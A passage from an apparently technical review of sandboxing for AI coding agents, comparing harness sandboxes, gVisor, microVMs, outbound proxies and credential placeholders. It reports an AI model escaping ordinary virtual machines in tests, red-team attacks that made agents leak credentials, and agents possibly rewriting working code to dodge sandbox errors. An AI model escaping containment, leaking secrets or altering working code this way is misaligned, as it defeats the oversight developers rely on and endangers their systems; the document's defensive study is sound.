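Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses also covers the harnesses' sandboxes. "Fallback" here means the offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

| Product | Sandbox for shell commands | Mechanism listed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap |
| Codex | On, with fallback | Landlock |
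| Cursor | On, with fallback | Landlock |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Docker |
| VS Code Copilot | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap |
| OpenCode | None | None |

The entries for Gemini CLI, Copilot and OpenCode come only from this comparison, and products change quickly. The makers' documentation for the other three broadly agrees with the table but adds some important details.

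The table leaves out Claude Code's retry outside the sandbox, described earlier. OpenAI says that in the default mode for local work, Codex can read files, edit the project and run routine commands. Under the "on-request" policy, it must ask before going further. The user normally answers, but a setting can send eligible requests to a second agent instead. Under the "never" policy, Codex doesn't ask, so a developer can combine that policy with the sandbox to remove the fallback.

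Codex also no longer relies on Landlock alone. Vaughan describes Landlock working together with Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, while the Mintlify guide still calls Bubblewrap an experimental option. The two sources may describe different versions of Codex.

In Cursor, the harness's rules about command text also determine which commands the kernel restricts. According to Cursor, commands on the user's allowlist skip the sandbox and run immediately. If a developer allowlists `make`, whatever the Makefile starts runs with the developer's full access. This makes the allowlist more dangerous than in a product that approves listed commands but still runs them in the sandbox.

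Some commands can't work inside Cursor's sandbox. In "Auto-review" mode, a classifier can let such a command run, tell the agent to try another approach or ask the user, according to Tech Dev Notes' (2026) copy of the documentation. A command may therefore run outside the sandbox without anyone having approved that specific command.

Other products also let some commands run outside the sandbox. According to *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the documentation for a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, the agent can by default ask to run a command that is incompatible with the sandbox directly on the user's machine. If an administrator turns this off, such commands fail unless they are on a list of exceptions.

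### How a sandbox fails in practice

The most visible failure is a command that works outside the sandbox but not inside it. Anthropic lists many examples for Claude Code. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. The JavaScript test tool Jest can hang because it relies on a file-watching program that is incompatible with the sandbox. On a Mac, some tools can't verify the certificates of the servers they contact. Most database programs can't connect even to a permitted host, because they try to connect directly instead of through the proxy.

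When the sandbox blocks an operation, the error message often doesn't mention the sandbox. A database program that the sandbox has cut off may report "Network is unreachable", as it would if the connection were broken. An agent could then waste time trying to repair a working network, or change the program to avoid the error. When Claude Code's proxy refuses a host, the harness adds the host's name to the command's result so the model can see the reason.

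A harness that offers to rerun each blocked command outside the sandbox gives the user a quick solution to all of these problems. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, one developer says that commands often fail in the sandbox and usually work when the agent retries them with more access. The developer can't tell why the first attempt failed, and a user in this position learns mainly that leaving the sandbox fixes things.

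Often a command needs only one more folder or host, and the developer can usually permit just that and keep the other limits. A restricted process can't gain the extra access while it is running, because nothing can loosen its Landlock rules and Bubblewrap sets up its folders at the start. But most shell commands finish quickly, and the harness can apply the new settings to the next one, as Claude Code does within the same session.

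A missing restriction is harder to notice than one that blocks necessary work. Linux has added features to Landlock over several years, so an older kernel may not support all of them. Salaün's guide recommends that programs check the Landlock version and leave out whatever the kernel doesn't support. The first three versions don't support rules for TCP ports, so a program that leaves them out can connect to any port. The first two also can't stop a program from emptying a file, even if a rule forbids writing to it. If the kernel has no Landlock at all, the guide's sample code prints a message and continues.

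Salaün's reason is that users should get as much protection as their kernel allows. This makes sense for a program such as a document viewer, which restricts itself in case it has a bug, because some protection is better than none. But if a coding agent's harness has stopped asking for approval because the sandbox is supposed to contain the agent's commands, a missing rule removes protection that the user was relying on in place of approval prompts.

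Claude Code partly deals with this by automatically approving commands only if they run inside the sandbox. But the sandbox still starts when the optional seccomp filter is missing, and sandboxed commands can then use Unix domain sockets. Developers can see that the filter is missing if they open a panel in the settings.

Sandlock checks the kernel when it starts and won't run if Landlock is older than version 6, which arrived with Linux 6.12. Developers with older systems can't use it, but it never silently applies fewer limits than they asked for.

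## Choosing between a shared kernel, gVisor and a microVM

Landlock, seccomp and Bubblewrap all depend on the kernel that also runs the developer's own programs. A sandboxed program still sends its system calls to that kernel. If a call triggers a kernel bug, an attacker may be able to bypass every limit the kernel enforces. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, such bugs are easy to fix but are the ones attackers exploit most often.

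A developer can reduce this risk by putting a second kernel between the program and the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, runs this kernel as an ordinary program that handles the sandboxed program's system calls. A microVM is a virtual machine that starts quickly and has few virtual devices, and the second kernel runs inside it.

### One file opened in three ways

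Suppose the packaging script in the invented release opens the source file `main.c`.

In an ordinary container, such as one started by Docker, the script has its own namespaces and usually its own system files, which come from a prepared bundle called an image. But the container shares the host's kernel, so the script's `open` call goes there. The kernel looks for `main.c` among the folders visible to the container and checks whether the script may read it. If so, it returns a file descriptor, a number the script uses to refer to the open file. The host kernel also handles the script's calls under Bubblewrap and Landlock.

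In gVisor, a script's system call goes to the Sentry, a program that acts as the script's kernel. By default, gVisor uses a method its *Platform Guide* calls Systrap, in which the host kernel uses seccomp to interrupt the script when it makes the call and then transfers control to the Sentry. The Sentry has its own implementation of Linux's system calls, file handling, memory management and networking, all written from scratch. gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives the example of a program requesting its own process number, which the Sentry looks up in its own table without passing the request to the host kernel.

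Opening `main.c` takes more work because the file is on the host. A process outside the sandbox, the Gofer, controls which host files the container can reach. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer opens the permitted folders and passes file descriptors for them to the Sentry. The Sentry later calls the host kernel to open `main.c` relative to one of these descriptors, and gives the script a separate descriptor.

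The Gofer used to open every file. When gVisor (2023) changed the default to let the Sentry open files, a test that repeatedly fetched a file's metadata ran more than twice as fast, and more realistic workloads took 12% less time. But the Sentry's seccomp filter now has to permit the calls that open files, and the Sentry needs the same privileges as the Gofer. An attacker who took over the Sentry could still reach only the folders the Gofer had supplied, as long as Linux's file isolation held. gVisor's *Filesystem* guide explains how to restore the older arrangement, which is slower but has a stricter filter.

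In a microVM, the script's system call goes to the guest kernel, a real Linux kernel that runs inside the virtual machine. Modern processors have a special mode that lets the guest kernel handle system calls and manage its own memory at nearly full speed. The processor returns control to the host when the guest does something it can't complete alone. On the host, the hypervisor, which is often part of the host kernel, controls this mode, and an ordinary program called the virtual machine monitor imitates the machine's devices.

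If the guest kernel already has `main.c` in memory, it can open the file without involving the host. Otherwise it requests the data from its virtual disk. The monitor receives the request and reads the data from a large file on the host that holds the disk's contents. The host kernel receives a request for part of that disk file, and neither it nor the monitor needs the name `main.c` to complete the read.

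### Which flaw would expose the host

These three routes determine what an attacker who controls the script has to break.

| Arrangement | What answers the script's system calls | Where a flaw would expose the host |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary container, Bubblewrap or Landlock | Host kernel | Host kernel |
| gVisor | Sentry | Sentry, and then the host kernel |
| MicroVM | Guest kernel | Hypervisor or monitor, and then any outer limits on the monitor |

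The table assumes that the developer has set up each sandbox correctly. If a sandbox includes the developer's whole home folder, the agent can access the files there without exploiting any flaw.

If sandboxed code shares the host's kernel, a single kernel bug can be enough for it to escape. Developers can expose less of the kernel by using seccomp to block rarely used system calls. But according to gVisor's introduction, a filter meant for all kinds of programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed. A coding agent needs that kind of filter, since nobody knows in advance what it will run.

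The gVisor entry is based on the developers' claim that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel. They argue that the two share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to be in both. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels, and a seccomp filter limits the host system calls it can make. This is a good argument, but it covers only attacks through system calls. The host kernel still has to interrupt the script for the Sentry, and the script's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor. gVisor's developers say that they can offer little protection against processor flaws.

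In a microVM, an attacker who exploits a bug in the guest kernel gains control of the guest only. Counting the guest kernel as a barrier would still be a mistake, because many developers let the agent work as administrator inside its own machine, where it controls much of the guest without needing a bug. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, assumes an attacker with full privileges inside the sandbox. Such an attacker still has to break out through the monitor or the hypervisor to reach the host.

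A virtual machine may not always isolate code better than gVisor, although people often assume it does. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but describes its guarantees as different from full virtualisation and potentially weaker. gVisor's developers reply that the comparison depends on the virtual machine. The code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, and the virtual machine monitor often runs without a sandbox of its own, so a flaw in it may give an attacker free access to the host. Both positions are reasonable, so a virtual machine should have few devices and its monitor should run inside an outer sandbox.

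### What gVisor does to compatibility

gVisor doesn't pass any system call straight through to the host, so a program can use only the Linux features that gVisor's developers have reimplemented, and they haven't reimplemented all of them. According to gVisor's compatibility notes, most of the missing calls are alternatives to ones it supports. For example, it doesn't fully support `io_uring`, a newer way to read and write data, but most programs check for it and use an older method if it's missing.

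gVisor also keeps a list of applications that work, and Claude Code is on it. This is reassuring about the harness but less so about the projects it works on, which can involve any compiler or test tool.

The best evidence on such projects comes from *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026). Tencent, a Chinese technology company, starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. The three engineers compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming tasks from ten collections. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers and 85.18% in gVisor. After a series of fixes, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

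The slight lead after the fixes doesn't mean that gVisor runs Linux programs better than Linux does, because some tests pass or fail by chance and the engineers ran retries only on their main collections. Two systems can also have equal totals but fail different tests. All 89 tasks in one terminal collection passed in ordinary containers, but two still failed in gVisor after the fixes. For most projects, though, the loss seems to be small. The engineers sent more than ten of their fixes to the gVisor project, so other users benefit too.

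Programs that work on Linux can fail under gVisor, and an agent may run into these failures. In one case, gVisor changed a value that Linux leaves alone when a program waits for input. This made the terminal program tmux loop needlessly, using 96.6% of a processor core. Sixteen tests of the file-synchronising program Syncthing failed because gVisor lacked the system call that copies part of a file. Some programs also expected files containing kernel information that gVisor didn't provide.

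Other failures in gVisor came from existing faults in the projects' own builds or tests. A test of an Android email program often failed in gVisor because one part of the build was deleting a folder while another part was writing to it. The test also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls had made the fault more likely to appear. A test of the website tool Jekyll failed about a third of the time in any environment, depending on the random order of the tests.

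Tan and colleagues recommend first repeating a failed command in an ordinary container. This is good advice for engineers, but a coding agent in gVisor has no ordinary container to use, so it may conclude that the project is broken and change code that works. A harness could rerun the command for the agent, but an ordinary container isolates untrusted code less strongly than gVisor, so the rerun should happen on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

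### What gVisor does to speed

Calculations run at full speed in gVisor because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, programs slow down mainly when they make system calls, handle many files or use the network. Compiling a project requires both heavy calculation and opening many files, so the slowdown varies by project.

Intercepting a system call in gVisor takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call, according to a gVisor (2021) article about its use at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company. At that rate, a build that makes ten million system calls would take about seven seconds longer. The figures are old and depend on the machine, so only their rough size is useful.

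The guide's measurements are even older. *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), a post on the project's mailing list, reported that gVisor read and wrote files five or six times faster than an ordinary container, the reverse of what the guide suggests. Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old and predated the faster Systrap method. He also thought something had gone wrong with Junior's test. A developer who wants to know how much gVisor would slow a particular project should time its build.

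*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives more recent figures for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to the time for reading files from start to end. Maiti considers this acceptable because each model call took 0.5 to 3 seconds and file access hardly affected how quickly the agents answered. These figures are the company's own estimates. Slower file reads would matter more for a coding agent that spends much of its time on builds.

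Two gVisor settings make a large difference. The first is how gVisor intercepts system calls. Its *Production guide* recommends a method that uses the processor's virtualisation features on a physical machine, and Systrap inside a virtual machine. The second is whether gVisor keeps checking folders shared with the sandbox for changes made on the host, as it does by default. Turning these checks off is faster, but according to gVisor's documentation, the sandbox may then work with outdated files or corrupt data. A developer who edits the project while the agent works on it should leave the checks on.

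### Firecracker, Kata Containers and libkrun

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor from Amazon, whose engineers published its design in 2020. Prasakis notes that Amazon uses it for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' code, and that commercial agent sandboxes such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use it. Amazon therefore relies on Firecracker to separate customers who have no reason to trust one another. According to Firecracker's design document, as quoted in Blaxel's vendor article *Running RL agents in secure sandboxes*, the monitor should treat everything the guest runs as malicious. Blaxel puts the memory overhead of each microVM at less than 5 megabytes, not counting the memory the guest uses.

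Firecracker is small partly because it leaves out most of an ordinary computer's hardware. The guest gets a few simple devices, such as a disk, a network card and a serial console, but no display or sound card. Each device needs code in the monitor to answer the guest's requests, so leaving out a device removes code that could contain flaws. A companion program, the jailer, starts the monitor with few privileges and a restricted view of the host's files, and a seccomp filter limits its system calls. The host kernel still enforces these limits if an attacker takes over the monitor.

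Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines. Companies can switch to it without rewriting their containers or replacing their container tools. In Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers across many machines, each pod (a group of one or more containers) gets its own kernel. One security disadvantage is that the host has to supply the container's files and network connection, which gives an attacker more code to examine.

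libkrun is a library that lets another program start a microVM. Fedora Magazine explains how to use it for a coding agent through Podman, a tool similar to Docker. The developer keeps the usual container commands and adds an option that selects the microVM. Some things work differently, however. The default memory is too small for many agents, so the kernel may kill their processes. The microVM also ignores the user account specified in the image and starts as administrator, so the setup in the article switches to an ordinary user before it starts the agent.

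gVisor is often the easier choice for a company that rents its servers, because it can run in ordinary cloud virtual machines. Some cloud machines can also run a microVM by allowing one virtual machine to run inside another, but this is slower and not every provider offers it. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because cloud virtual machines are cheaper to rent than the physical machines that, in their view, microVMs need, though that view is somewhat too strong.

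On a Mac, choosing Linux containers also means using a virtual machine, because they can't run directly on macOS. Docker Desktop starts them inside a Linux virtual machine, where they share a kernel that is separate from the Mac's. Seatbelt restricts programs that use the Mac's own kernel. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers but doesn't extend this claim to Seatbelt, because that comparison depends on which attacks the developer wants to stop.

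### Starting a sandbox 200 times

People usually object to virtual machines because they start slowly. Wang and Zheng include approximate start-up times in their comparison of Sandlock with other sandboxes. The right-hand column below multiplies each time by 200, a plausible number of commands for a long task, to show the total if every command ran in a new sandbox.

| Sandbox | One start | 200 starts |
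| :- | -: | -: |
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 1.2 s |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | 6 s |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 20 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 40 s |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | 60 s |

This comparison comes from one team, Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, the fastest entry. They describe how they timed Sandlock and an ordinary Docker installation, which took about 44 times as long, but they don't explain where the figures for Bubblewrap, Firecracker and gVisor come from.

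Sources disagree about whether gVisor or a microVM starts faster. Tan and colleagues list faster start-up among gVisor's advantages over microVMs, but in the table Firecracker starts in half the time gVisor takes. Fedora Magazine gives hundreds of milliseconds for a microVM. Part of the difference may come from what each team included in its measurement. gVisor's guide attributes most of the extra start-up time in its own test to Docker, so gVisor could start considerably faster without it. The table is therefore good evidence that Sandlock starts quickly, but weak evidence about whether gVisor or Firecracker is faster.

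Whether 20 or 60 seconds matters depends on how long the rest of the task takes. If each command follows one call to the model, and a call takes half a second to three seconds as in Maiti's deployment, 200 calls take 100 to 600 seconds. Starting a new Firecracker microVM for every command would add 3 to 20% to that, and Docker would add 10 to 60%. Wang and Zheng argue that a person waiting for the agent notices delays of hundreds of milliseconds, while NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtualisation often modest compared with that of the model. Both can be right, because someone watching a fast model notices the delay more than someone who has left the agent to work overnight.

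The harness can start one microVM at the beginning of the session and keep it open, instead of starting one for every command. Start-up then takes 0.1 seconds in total, less than Sandlock's 1.2 seconds for 200 separate sandboxes, though passing each command into the microVM also takes a little time. Keeping the sandbox open is also more convenient, because a test database started by one command is still running for the next, and packages need to be installed only once.

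### What a long-lived sandbox collects

A sandbox that stays open keeps whatever earlier commands left behind. NVIDIA lists downloaded packages, generated scripts, temporary files, saved credentials and code from previous projects. An attacker who gets into an old sandbox may therefore find secrets unrelated to the current task and tools that could help with the attack.

Changes to the sandbox's own programs are another danger. Suppose the agent in the invented release installs a hostile package that replaces the compiler. The sandbox protects the developer's laptop, but every later build in the same sandbox uses the altered compiler. The company could then send customers a harmful program even though nothing escaped the sandbox. If each command ran in a new sandbox built from a clean image, the altered compiler would disappear when the installation finished.

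However, a new sandbox doesn't remove a harmful script in the project folder, because that folder has to persist for the agent to keep its changes from one command to the next.

To limit the accumulation, NVIDIA suggests either creating a sandbox for a single task or command and destroying it afterwards, or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, for example weekly for a virtual machine. If a developer works on several projects in a week, a sandbox rebuilt weekly may collect credentials from all of them. One sandbox per task seems a better default for coding agents. It requires one start per task, keeps test servers running while the agent needs them and prevents one customer's code from being available during work for another.

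Within the task, the developer can still run each command in its own light sandbox. Starting one Firecracker microVM and then 200 Sandlock sandboxes inside it, one per command, would take about 1.3 seconds in total, if the figures in the table hold inside a virtual machine. The microVM can also supply the recent Linux kernel that Sandlock needs, even if the host's kernel is older.

### The dispute over a shared kernel

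NVIDIA's red team recommends always running agentic tools on a kernel separate from the host's, because coding agents routinely run arbitrary code. Code in a container, Bubblewrap or Seatbelt can attack the host's kernel directly, and a successful attack may give it control of the whole machine. However, a separate kernel is not among the team's mandatory measures. Those are limits on network connections, writes outside the project and changes to the agent's own settings, and a shared kernel can enforce all three.

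Wang and Zheng accept a shared kernel on a developer's workstation and reserve microVMs for hostile code on shared machines. They point out that developers often lack administrator rights and run many short commands, so preparing images and virtual machines is too much work for a command that lasts 50 milliseconds.

Public reports of damage partly support their position. An agent can delete the wrong folder or overwrite a settings file without exploiting a kernel bug, and a sandbox with a shared kernel can prevent both. A developer who doesn't use a sandbox gains far more from adopting a simple one than a Bubblewrap user gains from switching to a microVM. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of people who use coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The survey had only 80 respondents, recruited largely through personal and university contacts, so the exact share is unreliable. But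 a sandbox that takes an afternoon to set up will probably go unused.

The distinction between a workstation and a shared server is the weak point in their position. Their trust in the kernel is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the sandboxed program may contain an attacker's code, because a hostile package can attack the kernel on either machine. Sharing a server puts other customers at risk, but a developer's laptop may hold the keys to the company's systems. Who wrote the code and how promptly the developer installs kernel updates matter more than the type of machine.

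In 2026, engineers at Red Hat, a Linux software company, ran a test using a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that an ordinary program could exploit reliably. CISA had already listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. The engineers ran the same coding agent in three pods. The first used Kata Containers, the second used OpenShell, and the third used both. OpenShell is an NVIDIA project that limits file access and network connections but shares the host's kernel.

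The kernel attack compromised the host from the pod with OpenShell alone but failed in both pods with Kata. The engineers also ran a command that tried to send secrets to an outside address. OpenShell blocked it in both pods where it was installed, but the command succeeded in the pod with Kata alone, because a virtual machine forwards network traffic without checking whether it is allowed.

The engineers chose one attack for each product's known gap, so the pattern of results was predictable. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product. An update that fixed the flaw would also have protected the host in the case of the second pod. Still, the test is useful evidence that a kernel flaw can matter in practice and that a separate kernel doesn't replace network limits.

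A shared kernel is a reasonable choice when a developer supervises an agent on a familiar project, keeps the host up to date and wants protection mainly from mistakes. The case for a separate kernel is much stronger when the agent runs unattended, installs packages by strangers or works on code from outside the company. gVisor is a sensible compromise where microVMs aren't available, provided the project's tests pass in it.

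### Virtual machines and more capable models

A separate kernel doesn't guarantee containment either. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a security researcher's report that at least one AI model with strong cyber skills escaped ordinary virtual machines in tests in 2026. The researcher concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain such an agent. Ordinary virtual machines have many more devices than Firecracker, so the result doesn't show how well a small, jailed microVM would do. But it weakens the old assumption that only a rare and expert human attacker would find a way out.

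Installing updates promptly therefore matters more than it used to. With a shared kernel, the host kernel needs updating, and with gVisor, the Sentry does too. A microVM needs updates to its monitor, the hypervisor in the host kernel, and the guest kernel. Updating the host doesn't update the guest kernel, which usually comes from a stored image, so somebody has to rebuild that image and restart the sandboxes that use it. A microVM that has been running for months may still have an old guest kernel.

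The researcher also warns that even a harmless feature such as a display gives an attacker more code to exploit. A desktop virtual machine often comes with a display, sound, a shared clipboard and USB support, and a coding agent that works through a terminal needs none of these. For software that might be dangerous, Fedora Magazine recommends a full virtual machine or a cloud machine instead of a microVM. But a full virtual machine on the developer's laptop may well be a worse choice than a microVM if all its usual devices stay switched on. A cloud machine is safer because the developer's files aren't on it.

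Layers help most when the same flaw can't defeat all of them. Landlock rules inside the guest restrict the agent's commands but depend on the guest kernel, so an agent that controls that kernel can remove them. The monitor's jail is outside the guest, so it still applies. Network limits should also be outside, on the host or another machine, because an agent with administrator rights could switch off a proxy inside its own microVM. For an agent with strong cyber skills, the safest addition is to run the microVM on a separate machine that holds no personal files or company keys, so that the agent gains little if it escapes.

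## Deciding which files, hosts and credentials the agent can reach

An isolation boundary does not protect anything the developer lets through it. If a microVM contains a copy of the developer's private key and can connect to any website, a hostile script running inside it can read the key and send it to an attacker, even if the boundary works as designed.

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, which may be more than a developer expects. Anthropic warns that the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide. The list of permitted hosts starts empty, so at first a command that reads a key can't send it anywhere. Once the developer approves a host, a command may be able to send the key there. The rules for files, hosts and credentials therefore depend on one another.

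### NVIDIA's required and recommended limits

NVIDIA's red team considers three limits mandatory for coding agents:

- **Outbound connections.** The sandbox should block them except to known hosts. Otherwise an attacker can copy source code and keys, or open a connection through which to control the machine directly.
- **Writes outside the workspace**, the folder the agent is working in. A shell runs its start-up file automatically, so a command added there could later run with the developer's full access. Other settings files contain web addresses, which an attacker could change to redirect data.
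- **Writes to the agent's configuration files**, wherever they are. These files can define hooks and tool servers, which often run outside the sandbox, and standing instructions that influence later sessions. NVIDIA wants only the user to change them, by hand, with no way for the agent to ask for approval.

Claude Code's sandbox follows the last of these rules closely. To remove the protection from even one configuration file, a developer has to turn off all the sandbox's file limits.

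The red team recommends six further measures.

| Measure | Reason |
| :- | :- |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Other files may contain secrets and help an attacker explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole harness and everything it starts | Hooks and tool servers often run outside a sandbox that covers only shell commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Sandboxed code can attack a shared kernel directly |
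| Ask again each time an action would break a rule | One legitimate approval could otherwise cover a later attack |
| Supply only the secrets the task needs | Sandboxed programs often inherit all the developer's credentials |
| Replace or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Old code and secrets accumulate in it |

To turn these limits into rules, NVIDIA suggests four tiers:

1. The company forbids access to critical files outside the workspace. Neither a developer's settings nor an approval can override this.
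2. The agent can read and write freely in the workspace, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions allow what a particular job needs, such as reading one key for the company's code server.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that one action.

The second tier covers most ordinary work, so the user should rarely see a request. The first tier has to be precise, because if a company forbids access to the whole folder of private keys, a developer can't use the third tier to make an exception for the code server's key.

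NVIDIA's later findings suggest that keeping secrets away from the agent should be one of the mandatory limits. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of red-team attacks on various agents. Strict network limits forced the attackers to do everything through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable, but they could often still get it to reveal credentials in its chat replies.

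Most of these agents were connected to a chat service, and some answered anyone on the company's internal network. A coding agent on a laptop normally replies only to its developer, so leaking secrets through replies is less of a concern there. But the agent could also put a secret in a code change or a published package, which strangers may read.

### What an outbound proxy can check

An outbound proxy, such as the one Claude Code runs outside its sandbox, handles all the sandbox's connections because the kernel blocks any other way out. The proxy can apply three kinds of rule, depending on how much of the traffic it can read.

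The simplest network rule lists the addresses and ports the agent can reach. It works for almost any kind of connection but is often too broad, because several services can share an address. Wang and Zheng point out that a sandbox that allows the address of OpenAI's service may also let a program reach an attacker's service at the same address.

A rule can instead use host names. The release's upload program might request a connection to `uploads.example.com` through the proxy. If the name is on its list, the proxy opens an encrypted tunnel whose contents it can't read. It relies on the name the program supplied, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use an allowed name to reach a different host.

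Allowing a single host name can also give an agent access to a great deal. Docker's example is `github.com`, where anyone can post content, so an agent allowed to use the site could use it to pass data to a stranger.

The most detailed rules use the HTTP method and path. The method is the kind of request, such as GET to fetch something or PUT to upload it, and the path identifies the page or file. With these rules, the company could allow uploads to the folder for the new release but not changes to the account's settings. The proxy in NVIDIA's OpenShell can also check which program is making the request. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a rule can also restrict the values in a web address, such as to limit which files a program may download.

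An agent limited to GET requests can still leak data by putting it in a URL. The limit prevents uploads and deletions only if the service doesn't perform them in response to GET requests.

To check the method and path of an encrypted request, the proxy has to decrypt it. The upload program opens an encrypted connection to the proxy, which reads the request and forwards it to the hosting service over a second encrypted connection. But the upload program requires the server to prove its identity with a certificate from an authority it trusts. The proxy doesn't have the hosting service's certificate, so it has to create a substitute. The program will reject this substitute unless somebody has added the proxy's certificate authority to the sandbox's trusted list. Programs that accept only one particular certificate will reject it even then.

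This setup takes work, so many rules filter by host name only. NVIDIA's sample rule for installing Python packages allows two hosts and two installation programs, and lets their traffic through without inspecting it.

A proxy should also check which address an allowed name leads to. Many cloud machines can request their own credentials from a local address called the metadata service, and a sandboxed program could do the same if an allowed name pointed there. Claude Code's proxy therefore normally refuses a name that leads only to local addresses of this kind. Looking up a name can itself send data out, because the name goes to an outside server, so NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to trusted servers.

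### Keeping the real credential outside the sandbox

Even with a short list of hosts, a key inside the sandbox can leak to any host on it. The upload program needs to make authenticated requests, but it doesn't need to hold the key. Several sandboxes therefore give it a placeholder. In the release, this would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the real upload token to the proxy and specifies the hosting service as the only host that may receive it.
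2. The sandbox gets a random string in place of the token.
3. The upload program puts this string in its request, as it would a real token.
4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the string with the token and forwards the request.

If a hostile script sends the placeholder string to another site, the recipient can't use it. The proxy has to decrypt the request to replace the placeholder with the real token, so the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate authority here too. In Claude Code, if decryption is off, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the token stays safe. The token is at greater risk if the developer doesn't specify any hosts for it, because Claude Code's proxy then inserts it in requests to every permitted host.

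*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a similar arrangement and reports that a sandboxed program made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding a credential. The researchers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 credential files they looked for existed. All 16 checks gave the expected result. This is good evidence that the token stayed out of the places they searched, but little evidence about attacks on the proxy itself.

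A proxy can also limit how a program uses the token. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents, the proxy inserts a token only if the request's path matches and its contents pass a check for leaked data. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) replace the token with permission for specific actions, which a trusted program outside the agent carries out. They have a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

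None of these designs makes the credential harmless. In the healthcare deployment that Maiti describes, an attacker who takes over an agent can send authenticated requests through its proxy, but can't copy the keys and continue from another computer after the company shuts the agent down. The proxy also limits the rate and size of the agent's requests. But if the release's token allows its holder to replace old downloads, the agent can still replace them by mistake. The later section on live services covers this problem.

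This is why NVIDIA recommends short-lived tokens that permit only what the task needs, even when the agent never handles them directly.

### Tracekit Box as a worked design

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) combines these ideas in an open-source sandbox. Each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM with no network card. It can communicate only through a few channels to the host, which Ghosh calls doors and which carry commands, network connections, requests that use secrets, calls to the model and file changes. A separate program called the signer, which the agent can't reach, approves or refuses each command, connection and file change, and signs a record of the decision.

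Suppose the upload program requests a connection to the hosting service, which is on the permitted list. Like Sandlock, Box looks up the service's address once and uses only that address. It rejects private addresses, metadata services and the host's own address. The signer then allows or rejects the connection. Before sending any of the program's data, Box checks that the server name in the encrypted connection's opening message matches the one the program requested.

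For an unlisted host, Box asks the signer first and then waits up to two minutes for a person to approve the connection. It doesn't look up the host's name until the connection is approved, because the lookup itself could carry data out of the sandbox.

Once connected, Box replaces the placeholder with the real token only for the host the developer specified and only in one part of the request, normally the login header. If the placeholder appears elsewhere in traffic that Box can read, Box blocks the request and records the attempt. It also removes the token from replies, in case the service repeats it. To limit the risk from its certificate authority, Box creates a new one for each sandbox, valid only for the hosts whose traffic Box needs to read.

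A reviewer can later check the signed records without a network connection. A demonstration run produced 102 records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. When a secret is used, the record shows the secret's name and the destination, but never the secret's value. If Box can't save an essential record, such as one for the use of a secret, it stops the sandbox. Stopping is better than silently missing an entry, as an ordinary log may, because a reviewer could take the gap to mean that nothing happened.

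The signatures show that nobody has altered the records since the signer made them, but a job with validly signed records could still have been harmful. Box doesn't record everything that programs do inside the microVM, and by default it can't read encrypted traffic to a host unless the developer has linked a secret to that host. In all the runs Ghosh reports, the signer shared a user account with the rest of Box, so another program on that account could have forged records.

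Box passed all 13 of Ghosh's tests of the complete system, which included blocking an unlisted host and inserting a secret correctly. Testing its components with large numbers of malformed inputs revealed nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real token to another site while the record showed only the permitted host. A proxy that holds credentials needs to be as secure as the sandbox. No study has yet tested Box against a capable agent trying to escape, and the first version runs Firecracker without its jailer. Box is therefore more useful as an example of the design than as a proven product.

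NVIDIA's *Providers* describes placeholders that keep keys out of the sandbox in OpenShell, and Anthropic's documentation describes them in Claude Code. Ghosh's comparison says that OpenShell and Anthropic's sandbox software don't keep keys out, so it overstates how unusual Box is in this respect.

### How an allowed service extends the agent's reach

A permitted service may do things for the agent that the agent can't do from inside the sandbox. Ghosh's example is a service that downloads packages for the Go programming language from whatever host a request specifies. An agent that can contact only this service can still use it to send data to an unlisted host. The only solution Ghosh sees is a shorter list of permitted hosts.

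Background services on the developer's own machine pose the same problem. Anthropic warns that a sandbox allowed to send requests to Docker's service effectively has access to the host.

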